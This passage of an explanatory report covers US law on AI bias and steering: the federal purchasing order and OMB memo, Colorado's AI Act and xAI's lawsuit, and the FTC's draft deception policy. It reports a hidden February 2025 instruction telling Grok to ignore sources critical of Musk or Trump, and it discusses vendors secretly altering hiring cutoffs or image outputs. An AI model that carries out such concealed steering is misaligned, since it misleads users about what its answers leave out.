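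The content of the disclosure probably matters too. A general warning gives readers a reason to doubt the answer but doesn't tell them what the model left out. If a chatbot's answer on immigration mentions only the effect on wages, a note that it omitted the case for admitting refugees would give the reader something specific to consider. Experiments need to test that kind of disclosure separately.

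Disclosure can also work without changing how people read an answer. In the field experiment, people who received the hidden arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that expects users to discover a slant therefore has a commercial reason to avoid one. Publishing a system prompt also lets outsiders test it, as the *New York Times* did with Grok, even if most users never read it and would gain little protection from doing so.

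## Where US law draws the line between steering and fairness

American law has no equivalent of China's standard for chatbot answers. Federal officials have instead used the government's power as a customer and its authority over misleading advertising, while Colorado has regulated AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The federal government argues that Colorado's attempt to prevent discrimination is itself a kind of steering.

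### What federal agencies may buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It lets federal agencies buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that the model is nonpartisan and does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

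The order defines DEI in AI broadly, to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how races and sexes appear in a model's outputs, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The order's examples include an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races.

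Engineers can test for invented history or unequal refusals, but "incorporating" a concept is a much vaguer standard. Suppose a Labor Department official asks a chatbot whether employers treat black and white applicants alike. A truthful answer might mention the large field experiment in which human recruiters favoured white names. The truth-seeking principle supports including that result, but a critic could call it an appeal to systemic racism. The order names no right-wing dogma, so vendors have much clearer guidance about which left-wing ideas could lose them a contract than about which right-wing ideas could.

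Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model can therefore write a partisan speech when a user asks for one. The neutrality principle is also partly a disclosure rule, because a vendor can satisfy it by disclosing the judgments it has built in, for example through the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results.

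#### The paperwork

The White House budget office, OMB, turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo known as M-26-04, lists four things that agencies must request from every vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores;
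- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

An agency that needs more information can request the system prompt, a description of what the filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts. It can also ask about training done outside the United States, changes made by a reseller, and changes made to comply with the rules of any non-federal government, whether a US state such as Colorado or a foreign country such as China. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights.

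Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report bad outputs. The memo expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the model.

Vought's memo quotes the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes it more even-handed than the order, though the order's definition still applies. The memo also sets no passing score. China's standard requires 90% of tested answers to be acceptable, whereas an American agency receives documents and decides for itself whether a model is neutral enough. Those documents give agencies evidence about intent that outside researchers usually lack, but two agencies could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

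### Colorado's first law

Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205 in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The Colorado Revised Statutes' *§ 6-1-1701. Definitions* (2025) defines the term as any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, disability or ethnicity. The word "impact" means the definition includes disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group.

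Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from this discrimination in decisions about employment, lending, housing, healthcare and similar matters. They also had to disclose risks, and each violation could cost $20,000. The law did not require equal selection rates or any other particular fairness constraint.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", and the legislature later postponed it to 30 June 2026. Philip Weiser, the attorney general who would have had to enforce it, called it "really problematic". xAI quotes both remarks in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which it filed against Weiser on 9 April 2026.

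#### Compelled speech

xAI's main argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech or force anyone to speak. The company treats Grok's output as its own speech. Because the law made developers guard against discrimination that Colorado disapproved of while exempting efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", xAI says it would have had to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views on race. It cites *303 Creative v. Elenis*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that a state may not compel a business to express the state's preferred messages.

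Colorado's answer was due in June, but the court suspended the deadlines in April, so the state has not yet set out its defence. The most obvious defence is that the law regulated decisions rather than opinions. It applied when somebody used an AI output as a basis for a decision, such as whether to hire a person. A state can punish an employer for a discriminatory rejection even though the rejection letter consists of words. Asking Grok for an opinion on affirmative action would not have triggered the law.

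xAI has a partial response, because Grok is a general-purpose model. The complaint notes that personnel departments can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents. If xAI retrained the model to make those uses safer, its answers to political questions could change too. But the company could also add safeguards only to the hiring product, so the law would not necessarily have forced it to change what Grok says about politics.

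The complaint also describes Grok as answering "only to evidence and reason". That description is hard to reconcile with the February 2025 instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spreads misinformation. It also complicates the speech claim, because presenting Grok as a neutral fact-finding tool makes it harder for xAI to present Grok's answers as the company's own expression. A court could resolve this tension by protecting xAI's choices about what a truthful answer should contain, much as it protects an encyclopedia editor's choices.

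#### Equal protection

xAI also argues that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because it prohibited some discrimination while permitting discrimination that favoured diversity. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and took up the equal protection argument. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes its complaint, which says that companies would see disparities in their results, fear liability and adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared. In the department's words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

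Colorado could make two replies based on the law's text. First, the definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so a lawful difference in selection rates was not a violation. Second, the diversity exemption was narrower than xAI's quotation suggests, because it concerned expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants. That would include an employer advertising at more colleges, but not one rejecting a qualified applicant because of race.

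In response to the first point, the Justice Department argues that companies would act before any court had decided what was unlawful. That worry is realistic, because a cautious vendor might find it cheaper to equalise selection rates than to prove that a gap was justified, and when base rates differ, equalising them usually means treating the groups differently. But the worry depends on how the vendor reduces the disparity. If a screener's decisions change when the name on a résumé changes, removing that effect reduces a disparity by making the system treat people more alike. The equal protection argument is therefore much stronger against separate cutoffs for each race than against removing the effect of names.

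### The stay and the replacement law

The court has not heard either argument. On 27 April it approved the parties' agreement to pause the case. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) bars the attorney general from opening an investigation or beginning enforcement for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking the law. xAI must make that request within 28 days of Colorado adopting final rules. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and its wording is not limited to violations by xAI.

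Colorado did replace the law with Senate Bill 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the new statute as a lighter framework that focuses on disclosure. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), developers must give documentation to the businesses that use their systems, and those businesses must give consumers notices and explain adverse outcomes.

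Sun Media (2026), a Taiwanese news service, gives more detail. A person who is refused a job or loan must receive a plain explanation within 30 days, and can correct wrong personal data and ask for a meaningful human review. If someone wins a discrimination case under state law, the developer and the business that used the system share liability according to fault. The developer is liable only if the business used the system as intended and the system's output materially influenced the decision. Individuals cannot sue under the new act itself, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation.

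The replacement weakens xAI's original case. A duty to document a system's intended uses and limits is still literally compelled speech, but courts generally give states more room to require factual statements about products than opinions. xAI would probably need to file an amended complaint, which the court's order allows. Its best remaining target may be the shared liability, which still gives developers a reason to worry about disparities.

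Colorado published proposed rules in August and a revised draft on 6 October. When asked for more time, the state said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a promise does not bind the state and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the new obligations.

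The court's order, by contrast, binds the state. Suppose Colorado made its rules final on 15 December. xAI would have until 12 January to file its motion, and even if the judge ruled that same day, the attorney general could not pursue anything that happened up to 26 January. A real ruling would take longer. The new law can therefore take effect on 1 January before the state can enforce it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that effective date on 20 November. The case docket, last updated on 16 November, listed neither the injunction motion nor a ruling on the constitutional claims.

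### The FTC's theory of deception

The federal government is also opposing Colorado's law through the FTC. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed the day OMB issued its memo, directed the FTC to explain how federal consumer law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC approved its draft policy by a 2–0 vote and released it on 1 July 2026.

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement, omission or conduct is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choices. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC applies this test to AI by citing advertising that describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", along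 with a figure that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking. The agency concludes that consumers expect a system to aim for the best answer it can give, and that a company that secretly aims at something else may be deceiving them.

The clearest example of deliberate steering is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices". The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) lists two others: building in "equity" goals, and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) notes that the analysis is the same whether a company steers for profit, to influence public opinion or to obey a state law.

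Ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that models make because of technical limits, do not count as deceptive steering. A company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen.

#### Disclosure as the remedy

The FTC would not prohibit a company from giving its model a political or social aim, as long as it clearly tells people about that aim. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and neither would a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further a system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and lasting the disclosure has to be.

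This standard is stricter than the one in the purchasing order. A system prompt on GitHub could be "readily accessible" to a federal employee who knows where to look, but most of the public would never see it. xAI could publish an instruction there and satisfy the neutrality principle for a federal contract, while still misleading ordinary Grok users in the FTC's view. Even prominent disclosure may not protect those users much, since in experiments, warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its influence on them.

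#### The claim against state law

The FTC also says that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. It accepts that Colorado substantially revised its statute but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns", because a developer can still face liability for discrimination that occurs when customers use its product. A developer worried about that liability might secretly alter its model's outputs, and complying with Colorado law would be no defence against a federal charge of deception.

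The disclosure remedy undermines this argument. If a company can avoid deception by telling customers that it adjusted a hiring system to comply with Colorado law, it can obey both governments. Nothing in the descriptions of the new statute suggests that Colorado requires companies to hide their adjustments, and much of the statute consists of duties to disclose. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests that the FTC could fall back on arguing that the state law is an obstacle to federal policy because it encourages changes that companies would struggle to explain fully. That is possible, but it is a weaker claim than that Colorado forces companies to deceive people, and no court has tested either.

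#### Status

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appears in the Federal Register as a proposal with no effective date. The public could comment until 31 July 2026, and the agency does not seem to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final statement would create no new legal duty. Companies would learn from it how the FTC intends to use Section 5, but the agency would still have to prove each case.

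### The case for and against the FTC's draft

The argument for the draft begins with the fact that users cannot inspect a chatbot's training rules or know which facts it left out, whereas they can compare two vacuum cleaners at home. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, argues that as AI systems increasingly control access to information, their integrity becomes a matter of consumer protection. The FTC can also order companies to hand over information, which outside researchers cannot do. It used that power in 2025 to demand reports on child safety from seven chatbot companies, and could use it to obtain rater instructions and internal messages.

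Civil-liberties groups object to giving a government agency this role. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". They want the FTC to drop the proposal and return to its core work of protecting consumers.

Civil-rights groups worry about the draft's effect on work against discrimination, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations urged the FTC to withdraw it. Their concern has some basis, since the draft could cover the anti-discrimination training that Rozen and Godoy described. A company's lawyers might advise engineers to leave a known bias alone, because an uncorrected bias looks more like a technical limitation than a deliberate correction does.

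Other critics regard the draft as ordinary regulatory overreach. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, compares it to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers. He complains that the draft identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, states the legal burden more precisely. The FTC need not show that a particular person was deceived, but it must show a material claim or omission that was likely to mislead reasonable customers.

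Fentonmiller also relies on the First Amendment, citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media platforms, and a Supreme Court decision that protects video games. xAI cites *Moody* too, in its complaint against Colorado. If a model's answers are the developer's protected speech when Colorado tries to influence them, they are presumably also protected when the FTC does. The Justice Department can avoid the contradiction by relying on equal protection, but a court that accepted xAI's speech argument would give companies a strong defence against the FTC.

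The FTC would probably reply that it is regulating misleading advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument works well for explicit slogans. A company that calls its chatbot "truth-seeking" while hiding an instruction to protect its owner has made a claim that a court can check, and it could comply by dropping the slogan. But the FTC also relies on implied promises. If offering a general-purpose chatbot implies a promise of the most accurate answer, a company cannot comply by advertising less. It would have to describe its values in terms that the agency finds adequate, which comes much closer to regulating the answers themselves.

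The draft could even apply to changes that the White House wants. Because motive makes no difference, a company could be deceiving users if it secretly retrained its public chatbot to avoid "woke" answers and win federal contracts. A company that trained its model to decline to give political opinions could also be deceiving users, since avoiding sensitive topics without telling them is one of the FTC's examples. Either company would be safe if it told users prominently, as would a company that trains its model to promote diversity.

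### Three changes under the FTC's test

The test works differently for a hiring system, an image generator and a political chatbot. This table assumes that each company knowingly made the change and advertised the product as accurate.

| | Lower hiring cutoff for one group | Diversity instruction for images | Owner's hidden political instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user request or expect it? | Yes, if the employer ordered it; otherwise probably not | Not in a historical scene; unclear for an open request | No |
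| Would it matter to the user? | Yes, because it changes who gets an interview | Yes, if the picture is supposed to show what happened | Yes, if the user relies on the answer |
| Likely result if hidden | Deceptive if the vendor acted without telling the employer | Deceptive for some pictures, doubtful for others | Deceptive |
| Likely result if clearly disclosed | Not deceptive, but possibly illegal discrimination | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |

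The screener selected 50% of group A and 38% of group B. If its vendor silently lowers group B's cutoff until both rates are 50%, the employer receives 12 extra candidates under a rule it did not choose. That could be deceptive even if every qualification score remains correct, because the employer expected the same cutoff for both groups. If the employer asked for the lower cutoff, the vendor has done what its customer wanted, but applicants might still be misled. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC would consider the expectations of the people a company uses a system on, as well as those of its customers.

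Whether the employer knew about the rule matters under deception law, but disclosure would not make the cutoff lawful, because employment law is concerned with what the rule does to applicants. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 separately prohibits employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment-related tests, although it is not settled that every AI screener counts as such a test.

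A hidden instruction to vary race and sex may mislead users on some requests but not others. Someone who asks for a German soldier in 1943 expects a historically plausible picture, so deliberately changing the soldier's race is likely to mislead them. Someone who asks for a person walking a dog hasn't specified a race, so no particular choice would be wrong. In the second case, the FTC would have to show that users expected something else, such as the make-up of the real population or whatever the model would have drawn without the instruction, and neither expectation is obvious.

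Google's case also falls between the FTC's categories. Gemini's historical errors were unintended and resemble the technical failures that the FTC exempts, but they came from a deliberate design choice, which is not exempt. The draft would be easier to apply if it distinguished what a company intended from the mistakes that followed.

The test works best for an owner's instruction, such as the one given to Grok in February 2025. That instruction concealed relevant sources from users, served an objective they had not requested, and contradicted xAI's claim that Grok seeks truth. The FTC could rely mostly on the instruction and the advertising, without showing that Grok leaned right overall. xAI's statement that an employee acted without approval could matter to a case about deliberate design, but less so if the company had left the instruction in place after learning of it.

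So the test separates a hidden political instruction from an honest error, and a silent change from one the customer ordered. It does not separate steering from fairness engineering, because it depends on whether a change was disclosed, not on the reason for it. An openly partisan chatbot like Gab's Arya could pass, while a vendor that quietly equalised selection rates to help a disadvantaged group could fail.

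The other rules divide the three examples differently. Colorado's laws concern decisions about individuals' jobs, loans and similar opportunities, so they cover the hiring cutoff but not the images or Grok's political answers. The purchasing order is aimed at language models, although Vought tells agencies to use the same guidance for image generators where practicable. The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", with no exception for requests that don't specify race or sex. An agency could therefore object to a varied set of dog walkers even though the FTC would have trouble calling it deceptive.
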